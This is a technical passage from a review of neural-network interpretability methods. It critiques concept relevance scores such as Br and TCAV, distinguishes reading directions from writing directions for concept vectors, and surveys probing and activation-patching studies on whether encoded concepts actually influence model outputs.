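R² depends on the probe and the concept data as well as on the network. For nuclei area at one layer of the breast cancer network, R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.46 depending only on how the researchers pooled the activations. If μ/σ stayed the same, Br would vary fifteenfold. But μ/σ might change too, because each kind of pooling gives a different direction.

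Errors in the concept measure have a similar effect. Suppose the outlines of the nuclei are so rough that a third of the variance in measured area is random error. Even a perfect probe could not be expected to exceed an R² of about 0.67 on new patches. Redrawing the outlines accurately could raise R² to 1 and the unscaled Br by half, without any change to the network.

The R² factor is supposed to discount directions that predict the concept poorly. This is reasonable if Br describes how much evidence the analyst has, but not if it describes how much the concept matters to the network, as the name "relevance" implies. The difference matters when comparing Br across networks to see whether diagnostic factors are equally relevant in each, which is one of the uses Graziani and colleagues propose. Two networks could depend on nuclei area to the same degree but get different scores because a linear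 probe predicts area better from one of them.

R² is also an incomplete safeguard, because an accurate probe may be reading a correlated property instead of the concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore compares how much the outputs of equally accurate probes change after an edit to an irrelevant property of the input. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), importance scores based on concept vectors also absorb the contributions of correlated concepts. Suppose a probe for crowding reaches an R² of 0.8 entirely by reading nuclei size. Br for crowding is then 80% of the μ/σ for size, although the network may not use crowding at all.

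R² suppresses directions that predict nothing, such as those for the Euler number, but gives almost full weight to directions that predict the right concept for the wrong reason. The best argument for including it, that it suppresses meaningless directions, therefore holds only in part.

### Dividing by the largest score

The choice of concepts can change the scaled scores a lot. If the researchers had left texture correlation out of the 2020 breast cancer results, ASM's score would have been −1 instead of −0.53. Contrast would have risen from 0.27 to 0.51 and area from 0.10 to 0.19.

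The scaling also guarantees that some concept gets a score of 1 or −1, even if no concept matters. Unscaled scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 1 and 0.5, and so do scores of 4 and 2. This is a serious problem for comparing networks, because two networks would look identical even if every unscaled score were 200 times higher in one than in the other. Scaling also worsens the earlier problem with small values of σ. If one concept has an unscaled score of 100 because its σ is close to zero, other concepts' scores of 1.2 and 0.3 shrink to 0.012 and 0.003.

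Neither of Graziani and colleagues' reasons for the scaling removes these problems. Dividing every score by the same number leaves their order and proportions unchanged, so the comparison between concepts is as fair as it was before. A large set of concepts is more likely to include an important one, but isn't guaranteed to. The scaling is harmless in a single ranking, where it only makes the numbers easier to read.

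### When a count and a mean disagree

The published TCAV score of 0.34 and positive Br score for nuclei area can both be right if a minority of large positive sensitivities outweighs many small negative ones.

A sigmoid output can easily produce such a disagreement. In this example, 100 patches fall into two groups, and "raw slope" is the change in the raw output per unit step towards larger nuclei.

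| Patches | Tumour probability *f* | *f*(1 − *f*) | Raw slope | Sensitivity of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 66 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | −1 | −0.0099 |

The TCAV score is 0.34. The mean sensitivity is 0.34 × 0.25 − 0.66 × 0.0099, or about 0.078, so Br is positive. The patches the network is uncertain about dominate the mean, because the sigmoid is about 25 times steeper at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.99. For the raw output, the mean is 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, and Br would be negative. The sign of Br can therefore depend on whether the analyst uses the two-class version, which differentiates the probability, or the multi-class version, which differentiates the raw output. It isn't possible to tell from the two published scores for area whether this happened in the breast cancer network.

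Giving uncertain patches more weight makes some sense, since a small change is most likely to alter their diagnosis. The mean also correctly measures how the average probability responds to a very small step. However, a pathologist who takes a positive Br to mean that larger nuclei raise this network's tumour probability would be wrong about two thirds of the patches in the example.

TCAV isn't clearly the better guide in these cases. Schnoor and colleagues object that it jumps at zero, so a tiny error in the concept vector can reverse an input's vote. For a concept with almost no influence, collecting more examples makes the vector more stable but may leave the votes as unpredictable as coin flips. They propose replacing each vote with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and α controls its steepness. A sensitivity of zero then counts as half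 a vote. With α set to 10 for illustration, the 100 patches in the table score 0.64 instead of 0.34. The same sensitivities can thus produce scores on either side of the neutral value of 0.5, depending on how abruptly the vote changes near zero.

### Averages and harmonic means

Other composite scores also let different results look alike, although they avoid some of the faults of Br. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests methods that look for the part of a language model's activation that encodes one attribute, such as the continent of a city. The test copies that part from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". If the method has isolated the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. The Cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes as intended, the Iso score is the share in which other attributes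 stay correct, and the final score is their average. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that decompose activations into separate features, uses the same kind of average.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a harmonic mean instead. They change the grammatical number of a sentence's subject in BERT's activations, and use separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness (*C*) measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity (*S*) how little it changed another property. This is a different meaning of selectivity from the one Hewitt and Liang use. The combined score is

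reliability = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

The table shows results from both studies, in percent. DAS and MDAS intervene on a subspace of the activation, and DBM and MDBM on a set of neurons. MDAS and MDBM are also trained to leave other attributes unchanged. FGSM shifts the activation to change a nonlinear probe's prediction, while AlterRep pushes it across the boundaries of INLP's linear classifiers.

| Method and test | Type of mean | Target changed | Rest unchanged | Combined score |
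|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, cities | Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| MDBM, cities | Average | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DBM, verbs | Average | 71.2 | 15.7 | 43.4 |
| MDAS, verbs | Average | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |
| FGSM, grammatical number | Harmonic | 89.2 | 39.9 | 55.2 |
| INLP, grammatical number | Harmonic | 33.1 | 77.9 | 46.4 |
| AlterRep, grammatical number | Harmonic | 100.0 | 71.6 | 83.5 |

DAS and MDBM have nearly the same average score for cities, but DAS changes the target more often and disturbs more of the other attributes. The average is more misleading for verbs. MDAS changes the target in only 8.8% of trials, yet it scores higher than DBM, which changes the target in 71.2%. An intervention that did nothing would score about 48, because the model already answers about 95% of the verb prompts correctly. MDAS scores barely above that baseline, and DBM scores below it.

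Canby and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to prevent this. With a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1, reliability is 0, whereas the average would be 0.5. A product would also be 0, but neither the product nor the harmonic mean can distinguish a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.4 from the reverse. The difference matters in their experiment because more reliable interventions generally damaged BERT's grammar more, which they attribute largely to completeness. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the harmonic mean but also reports completeness and selectivity separately.

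These scores also depend on choices outside the model. Iso averages over whichever other attributes the researchers test. Country and language are hard to separate, for example, so dropping language from the list would probably raise the Iso score for country. Completeness and selectivity depend on the probes used to check them, although Canby and colleagues got similar results with linear and nonlinear probes. They also suggest that removal methods such as INLP score poorly partly because these methods produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on. But all the components lie between 0 and 1 and none involves dividing by a standard deviation, so unlike Br, these scores can't become infinite or rank a tiny, consistent effect above a large one.

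Combining scores makes more sense for interventions than for concepts, because a good intervention has to change its target and leave everything else alone, and a researcher choosing between methods needs some way to trade one against the other. A concept doesn't have to be both encoded and influential. If a network encodes stain perfectly and ignores it, that is a complete and useful finding, but a low combined score would make stain look like a concept that the network barely encodes.

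A product can be a meaningful score. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) multiplies a concept's representation in an image by the weight it receives, and the products add up to the number that a sigmoid turns into a probability. Each product is therefore a contribution to an output, but R² times μ/σ doesn't contribute to anything the network computes.

*Language Unalignability* (2026) instead subtracts the effect of an intervention from a probe's accuracy above chance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A concept that is perfectly encoded but unused scores 1, so the difference reveals the mismatch that a product hides. However, it doesn't show how large either value is. A difference of 0.1 could mean an encoding of 0.9 and an effect of 0.8, or an encoding of 0.1 and no effect.

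## Should the direction that reads a concept also be used to test its influence?

The direction that reads a concept usually shouldn't be used to test its influence. The vector that best predicts a concept from an activation generally differs from the vector along which the activation moves when the concept changes. TCAV, RCAV and Br all fit a vector to predict the concept, then test how the output changes with a step along it. Such a test can miss a real effect or show one that doesn't exist, even if the vector predicts the concept perfectly.

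The reading direction is the vector whose inner product with an activation estimates the concept. The writing direction is the direction activations move when the concept changes. Much of the literature calls the reading direction a filter or decoding direction, and the writing direction a pattern, signal or encoding direction. The name "encoding direction" is easy to misunderstand because the usual measures of encoding, R² and probe accuracy, are computed from the reading direction.

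### Filters and patterns in brain recordings

Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on brain recordings, for example to detect which hand a person is imagining moving. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show that a channel can have a large weight even if it doesn't record the brain regions involved. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

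A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average recordings for two conditions are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel distinguishes them. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier uses weights proportional to (1, 2) to cancel some of it. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination. The pattern, which describes how strongly the condition appears in each channel, is proportional to (1, 0).

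The task determines which vector is useful. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the filter, because it has to recover the signal accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because relying on the filter might lead them to remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a linear filter into a pattern. For a single filter *w*, the formula is

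pattern = Σ*w* / variance of (*w* · *a*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings and *a* is one recording. Researchers still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw weights often fall on sources that only help to cancel noise.

### The two directions in one layer

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose a layer of a tumour classifier has the activation

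*a* = (*c* + *n*, *n*)

where *c* is the size of the nuclei and *n* is the darkness of the stain. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and for now they are independent. The first number is an estimate of size that dark dye inflates, and the second records the dye alone.

Since *c* = *a*₁ − *a*₂, a regression with weights (1, −1) reads size perfectly (R² = 1). But if the nuclei grow by one unit and the stain stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0). The table shows how this difference affects two possible heads.

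| Output | The same output in terms of *c* and *n* | Derivative along the reading direction (1, −1) | True effect of raising *c* by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | *c* + 2*n* | 0 | 1 |
| −*a*₂ | −*n* | 1 | 0 |

Testing along the reading direction gives the wrong answer both times. A step of (1, −1) lowers *n* by 1 and raises *c* + *n* by 1, so it raises *c* by 2. The derivative therefore equals twice the effect of size minus the effect of stain. Scaling the vector to length 1 would change the 1 in the third column to 0.71, but both answers would still be wrong.

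The conversion formula gives the right direction here. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the variance of the reading is 1. The formula also shows that the reading and writing directions are the same if the numbers in an activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Using the reading direction can also make a correction look like a bias. Suppose the head computes *a*₁ − *a*₂, which removes the influence of the stain and leaves the size of the nuclei. Darker stain moves the activation along (1, 1), where the derivative is 0, so it doesn't change the tumour score. But a probe reads stain perfectly along (0, 1), where the derivative is −1, which wrongly suggests that darker stain lowers the score. Stain is a suppressor here, meaning a variable that has no statistical association with the target but helps a model predict it.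 *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature model with the same weights. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a protected attribute can get a high importance when the model only uses it to remove related variance from other variables. An auditor could then accuse a model that corrects for age of relying on it.

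Erasing a concept depends on the distinction too. Projecting out the stain's reading direction, (0, 1), turns the activation into (*c* + *n*, 0), and a new probe can still partly recover the stain from *c* + *n*. For a concept measured by one number, LEACE effectively uses both directions. It reads the stain along (0, 1) and subtracts the result along (1, 1), which leaves (*c*, 0).

### Pattern-based concept activation vectors

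Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought the idea of patterns to concept activation vectors. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activation. They reverse the regression and predict each number in the activation from the label *t*:

pattern-based CAV = covariance of *a* and *t* / variance of *t*

For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, so there is no penalty to tune. The pattern also scales sensibly with the activation. If one number in the activation becomes 1,000 times larger, its entry in the pattern does too, whereas its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller.

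To compare both kinds of CAV with the true direction, the researchers needed concepts that they could add to an image or remove from it. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images
- hand X-rays for estimating a child's bone age, with the brightness raised in 20% of the images from one age group
- FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, in which one body part defined each of ten classes and the other parts were random

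The difference between an image's activations with and without the concept gave the true writing direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true directions than the ordinary CAVs on all three datasets, but the ordinary CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. A researcher who chose the vector with the best classification score would therefore have chosen the worse one for testing influence.

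The evidence from TCAV scores is weaker. Each bird class depended on one part, so the score for that part should have been far from the neutral 0.5. The distance was the maximum possible, 0.5, in all three networks tested with pattern-based CAVs, but only in ResNet18 with ordinary CAVs. However, this measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a TCAV score of 0 would also count as perfect, even though it would mean that the defining part always lowers the class output.

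A repair experiment tests the directions more directly. The researchers fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along a CAV, to stop it from using the timestamp or the brightness. They then added the artefact to every test image. The table shows accuracy on these images. The ordinary CAV comes from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier.

| Network | Direction penalised | Bone age, brightness raised | Skin lesions, timestamp added |
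|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary CAV | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| VGG16 | Pattern-based CAV | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | None | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary CAV | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | Pattern-based CAV | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary CAV | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Pattern-based CAV | 0.61 | 0.61 |

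The pattern-based CAV did better in five of the six comparisons, by a wide margin for VGG16 on skin lesions. The exception was ResNet18 on bone age, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlated with the artefact. The repair also reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin lesion images, from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern-based CAV and to 0.82 with the ordinary one. For real band-aids in the skin photographs, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy.

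Pahde and colleagues still recommend ordinary CAVs for detecting whether an image contains a concept. They leave the problem of correlated concepts to future work.

### Correlated concepts

Correlation can make the estimated writing direction wrong as well. Suppose size and stain in the earlier layer now have a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because the hospital with the most advanced tumours uses darker dye. Then *c* has a covariance of 1.5 with *c* + *n* and 0.5 with *n*, so the estimated writing direction is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

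| Output | Reading direction (1, −1) | Estimated writing direction (1.5, 0.5) | True effect of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −*a*₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Neither direction gives a correct answer for either head. The estimated writing direction has absorbed some of the effect of the stain.

With a linear head, the derivative along the estimated writing direction equals the slope from regressing the output on the concept. For example, the output −*a*₂ equals −*n*, and its covariance with *c* is −0.5. The test therefore provides no more causal information than a scatter plot of the output against the concept. This was less of a problem in FunnyBirds because the other body parts were random.

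Whether (1.5, 0.5) is wrong also depends on why the concepts are correlated. If larger nuclei took up more dye, enlarging them would darken the stain, and (1.5, 0.5) would correctly describe the total change. If the correlation comes from which hospital treats which patients, changing the size of the nuclei wouldn't change the dye. The activations alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

If the analyst has measured the stain, they can correct for it by regressing each number in the activation on size and stain together. The coefficients for size and stain are 1 and 1 for *a*₁, and 0 and 1 for *a*₂. The two size coefficients therefore give (1, 0), the true writing direction. This method corrects only for correlated concepts that the analyst has measured, and it becomes unreliable if the concepts almost always occur together.

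### Making concept directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, take a different approach. They found that pattern-based CAVs for correlated concepts point in similar directions. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men, so a step towards "necktie" is partly a step towards "beard". They therefore fit the CAVs for all concepts together and minimise

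loss = pattern-fitting loss + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

Each row of *C* is one CAV of length 1, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The second term is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular, and α sets that term's weight. The analyst can also give chosen pairs a larger weight.

The researchers tested the method with VGG16 and ResNet18 on the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA and on a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of birds with a given beak had a matching tail. After 300 rounds of fine-tuning, the CAVs were perpendicular or almost perpendicular, and their average AUC for separating images with a concept from images without it fell only slightly. The drop was largest for "young". In a separate test on VGG16 that varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 worked well, but AUC dropped sharply at high values.

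Two applications suggest that the perpendicular directions are useful. In an image generator, steps along the original necktie direction also added moustaches and glasses, while steps along the perpendicular direction mostly added a necktie. The second application was repairing a trained network. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the rest, and made a white box more common on timestamped images. After training the network, they subtracted the timestamp direction from its activations. Subtracting the original direction slightly improved accuracy on timestamped images but considerably reduced it on clean ones, while the network did well on both when they subtracted the perpendicular direction.

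However, a network's true writing directions may not be perpendicular. In the two-number layer, they are (1, 0) for size and (1, 1) for stain, which are 45 degrees apart. With a covariance of 0.5, the estimates are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), only about 15 degrees apart. If we turn the estimates away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular, the direction for size becomes roughly (0.95, −0.32). For the output −*a*₂, the sensitivity along the size direction, scaled to length 1, then changes from −0.32 to +0.32. The right answer is 0, so the corrected estimate is about as wrong as the original, with the opposite sign.

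AUC wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it measures how well a vector reads a concept. The new direction for size lies between the true writing direction and the reading direction, so it could read size better than before while being no better for testing influence. This may partly explain why Erogullari and colleagues saw AUC rise slightly at low α, although they attribute the rise to fitting the concepts jointly.

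### Learning the directions in pairs

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a reading and a writing direction for each concept without any concept labels. They treat the activation at each position in an image as a sum of concept signals, unrelated signals and a constant. The method has four main parts:

- It groups activations by direction, so that each position belongs to only a few groups. The boundary of each group gives a reading direction and a threshold for detecting the concept.
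- It estimates the writing direction from the covariance between the activations and the reading, using only positions where the detector finds the concept.
- It penalises any overlap between one concept's reading direction and another's writing direction.
- It moves activations to a point where every detector is undecided, and favours directions for which the network's own prediction is then as uncertain as possible.

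Computing the covariance only over positions that contain the concept handles mutually exclusive concepts. A position that shows a car doesn't show a tree, so the two signals are negatively correlated across all positions. The researchers assume that this dependence disappears among positions that show a car. The restriction wouldn't help with the size and stain of nuclei if stain rises steadily with size, because the slope is the same among large nuclei as among all nuclei.

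The penalty on overlap is meant to keep a change in one concept from altering the reading for another. In the two-number layer, a change in stain doesn't alter the reading for size because the reading direction for size, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the writing direction for stain, (1, 1). The writing directions for size and stain don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

In a synthetic test with three concepts and eight numbers per activation, the method recovered the true writing directions. Its error in reading the concept values was 0.06 with the overlap penalty and 0.31 without it.

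The true directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues devised a different check. They gradually altered an image to increase a concept's reading, recorded how the activations moved, and compared that movement with the learned writing direction. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for about 90% of concepts. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so 0.7 is much stronger evidence here than in the two-number layer, where the reading and writing directions themselves have a cosine of 0.71. But the altered images maximise a detector's response, which isn't quite the same as adding more of the real concept.

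The researchers also studied five image networks and named the concepts afterwards using about 63,000 annotated images. The table compares 448 directions from their method with those from two standard ways of decomposing activations, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Precision is the share of a detector's positive results that match the annotation. Influence is the average absolute RCAV score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

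| Network | Method | Precision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PCA | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | NMF | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | Direction pairs | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| VGG16 | PCA | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| VGG16 | NMF | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| VGG16 | Direction pairs | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In ResNet18, the directions that matched human concepts best had the least influence. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts may affect many classes, while a purer one affects only a few. VGG16 doesn't follow this pattern. The influence scores come from RCAV, which counts only the sign of each change, so they measure how consistent an effect is, not how large.

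They also report that their writing directions influence ResNet18 more than pattern-based CAVs fitted with labels. Their evidence is that the pattern-based CAV had a significantly stronger effect in only 34% of concept-class combinations. A share below half is weak evidence for this claim, because the CAV counted as stronger only if it beat every learned direction with the same name, and some names had several.

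A small repair experiment gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of direction. The researchers trained a network to recognise three chess pieces and printed the word "rook" on half of the rook pictures in the training set. When they put the word on every test picture, the network classified every piece as a rook. Their method found the word without labels, and the writing direction it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the pattern-based CAV. Without changing the network's weights, they then subtracted the writing direction wherever the detector found the word.

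| Test pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| With the word | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Subtracting the reading direction instead gave no improvement, even though that direction detected the word well. Nine out of ten random directions also gave no improvement. This evidence is limited because the network is tiny and the shortcut is artificial.

### What this means for Br

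Br multiplies R² by sensitivity, and takes both from the same regression vector. R² correctly measures how well that vector reads the concept, but sensitivity measures the response to a step along the vector, which may change several concepts at once. The product may therefore combine how well the vector reads one concept with the influence of several.

In the two-number layer with independent size and stain, suppose the output is the sigmoid of −*a*₂. Every sensitivity along (1, −1) is then positive and R² is 1, so nuclei size would tie for the highest Br score of any concept, although changing it doesn't affect the output. If the output were the sigmoid of *a*₁ + *a*₂ instead, every sensitivity along (1, −1) would be 0, although size does affect the output.

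Multiplying by R² can't prevent these errors, because the regression achieves its high R² by cancelling the stain, and this also turns the vector away from the writing direction. In ridge regression with a penalty of λ for each patch in the sample, the fitted direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). As λ grows from 0, the direction turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) and the prediction gets worse. Choosing λ for the best prediction is the right way to measure encoding, but in this example it gives the worst direction for testing influence.

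The earlier arithmetic in favour of a product has the same weakness. It relies on the assumption that a rise in predicted area changes nothing else in the activation that affects the output, but a step along (1, −1) also changes the stain.

An analyst can avoid the conflict by running two regressions on the same patches. The first predicts nuclei area from the activations and gives R². The second predicts each number in the activation from area and the other measured concepts, and gives the writing direction. Graziani and colleagues had six measures for each of their 300 patches, so they could have done both without collecting more data. The second regression has only a few predictors, so it still works when the activation contains more numbers than there are patches.

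R² is then no longer evidence that the vector used to test influence is accurate, so that vector needs its own check. Where editing the images is practical, the best check is to change the concept in some of them and compare the resulting change in activations with the estimated direction, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps.

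## Do encoding and influence come apart in trained networks?

How well a trained network encodes a concept can differ from how much that concept influences its output. The clearest cases involve information that a network encodes but doesn't use. Evidence is weaker for concepts that affect the output even though probes read them badly. Some published mismatches may only mean that the probe or the intervention wasn't good enough.

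Some of the early evidence comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), in which networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still predicted the tense of new sentences from these networks' activations with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks trained on the ordinary data started with random vectors instead, accuracy was 60–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

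These networks didn't need tense for their task, but their answers may still depend on it. Training only on past-tense sentences never penalises a network for responding to tense, so a present-tense sentence might change its answers. Testing this requires an intervention, as in amnesic probing.

### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang compared probes with activation patching at each of the 12 layers of their shape-counting vision transformer. They fine-tuned it on synthetic images containing one to ten black shapes, either small squares or longer rectangles, and it counted the shapes in new images without error. Each layer has a vector, called a token, for each image patch, plus an extra token called CLS, from which the classifier produces the answer.

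The main experiments used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. The researchers copied tokens between the two images in six ways.

| Token copied | Copied into | Change in answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | One-shape image | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patch where the rectangle had been | Two-shape image | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square, from the two-shape image | One-shape image | 1 to 2 | Middle |
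| Square, from the one-shape image | Two-shape image | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS, from the two-shape image | One-shape image | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS, from the one-shape image | Two-shape image | 2 to 1 | Final |

Copying the square's token changes the answer, which is surprising because the same square is in both images, so the copy doesn't add or remove any shapes. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images in total and report that the pattern is general.

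They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. Every probe did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy rose sharply to above 90% for CLS but more slowly for tokens that contain a shape, which reached 90% only in the final layers. Probes could read the count from CLS in the middle layers, where patching it had no effect. Patching the shape tokens did have an effect in the middle layers, but probes could read the count from them only in the final layers.

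Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. In the middle layers, the network may still be moving information from the shape tokens to CLS. A change to a shape token can therefore affect the answer, while information that arrives later overrides a change to CLS. By the final layers the transfer is over, and only CLS affects the answer.

The architecture guarantees part of the final-layer result. The classifier in a standard vision transformer uses only CLS, so after the last exchange of information between tokens, the count encoded in the shape tokens cannot affect the answer. In slightly earlier layers, the lack of an effect is informative but less conclusive. Background tokens also encode the count by then, so replacing one or two shape tokens leaves many others with the original count. A stronger test would replace all the shape and background tokens and leave CLS unchanged.

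The middle-layer result is harder to interpret because patching replaces a whole token of 768 numbers. Something in the square's token affects the answer, but it may not be the count. For example, the token might encode only whether the image contains another shape. For images with one or two shapes, this signal and the exact count predict the same result.

Images with more shapes help separate the two explanations. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from a three-shape or four-shape image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never higher. This fits a signal for "at least one other shape" better than an exact count. But that signal can't be the full explanation, because copying one of the squares as well raised the answer to 3 when the source image had four shapes and left it at 2 when the source had three.

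The probe and patching results may disagree less than they seem to. The probe was scored on picking the exact count from ten possibilities, while the main patching experiments only required the answer to move between 1 and 2. A probe trained to distinguish one shape from several might have done well on the same tokens. The probes also had only 750 training images, which isn't many for vectors of 768 numbers. These results aren't good evidence that a network can use a concept without encoding it, because it is at least as likely that the probe was trained to predict a more precise quantity than the token encodes.

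### Quantities that never reach the answer

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide a cleaner case of unused information. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, the answer is

*y* = ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, 255/16 rounds down to 15, and the remainder is also 15. The formula suggests that a network might compute *B*^*D*, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder. The three trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases they hadn't seen.

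Linear probes seemed to confirm this sequence. The table shows the best average R² on held-out data, and the R² of a linear regression on *N*, *B* and *D* themselves.

| Quantity | R² from activations | R² from *N*, *B* and *D* |
|---|---|---|
| *B*^*D* | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| *N*/*B*^*D*, before or after rounding | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes decode the powers and quotients best in the early layers, at the position of the digit *D* in the prompt. They decode the final answer best near the end of the network, at the positions that produce the output.

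However, probes on untrained copies of the networks could recover much of this information, in some cases nearly as well as after training. At the *D* position, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score for *B*^*D*, but at most about 33% for the quotients. The high R² for the quotients is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned to divide.

The researchers then tested what information the output positions get from the *D* position. In a transformer, each position collects information from earlier positions through attention. Blocking attention between the *D* position and the output positions in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, but blocking it only in layers 4–9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking it in layers 2–9 left it at 91%. Accuracy fell to 35% only when they also blocked layer 1. The networks relied mainly on information that leaves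 the *D* position very early, although probes read the quotients best at layer 2.

The researchers used patching to identify what that information was. For each prompt, they chose three donor prompts that each differed from it in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. In all layers, they replaced the information that the output positions received from the *D* position with the donor's, and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

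| Donor differs in | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

If the networks used the quotient encoded at the *D* position, a donor with a different *N* should have changed the answer, because the quotient depends on *N*. It never did, and the output positions took only the value of *D*.

This null result is convincing because the last row shows that the same intervention, at the same place, can change almost every answer. Information at the position of the digit *D*, including the quotient, also can reach the output positions only through the connection that Darade and Thorat patched, because *D* comes just before the output positions in these prompts and a position can only receive information from earlier ones.

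But their claim is narrow, because the output positions might still divide *N* by *B*^*D* themselves, and the researchers didn't analyse that part of the calculation. They found a reduced network that kept about a fifth of the attention connections and still got 93% of answers right. In it, *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. They suggest that quotients may appear elsewhere because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so calculations that are useful at one position can leave similar results at others.

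### Weak effects in language models

A weak effect is harder to interpret than a null result with a good control. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" and "a dolphin is a cetacean". For each parent category, such as France, they estimated a direction in the activations of its members. They measured accuracy as the share of test items whose activation had its largest inner product with the correct parent's direction.

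Their causality score comes from an intervention. To move Paris from France to Germany, in every layer they subtract the France direction from the activation of "Paris" and add the Germany direction. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows accuracy followed by causality for four models.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
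|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
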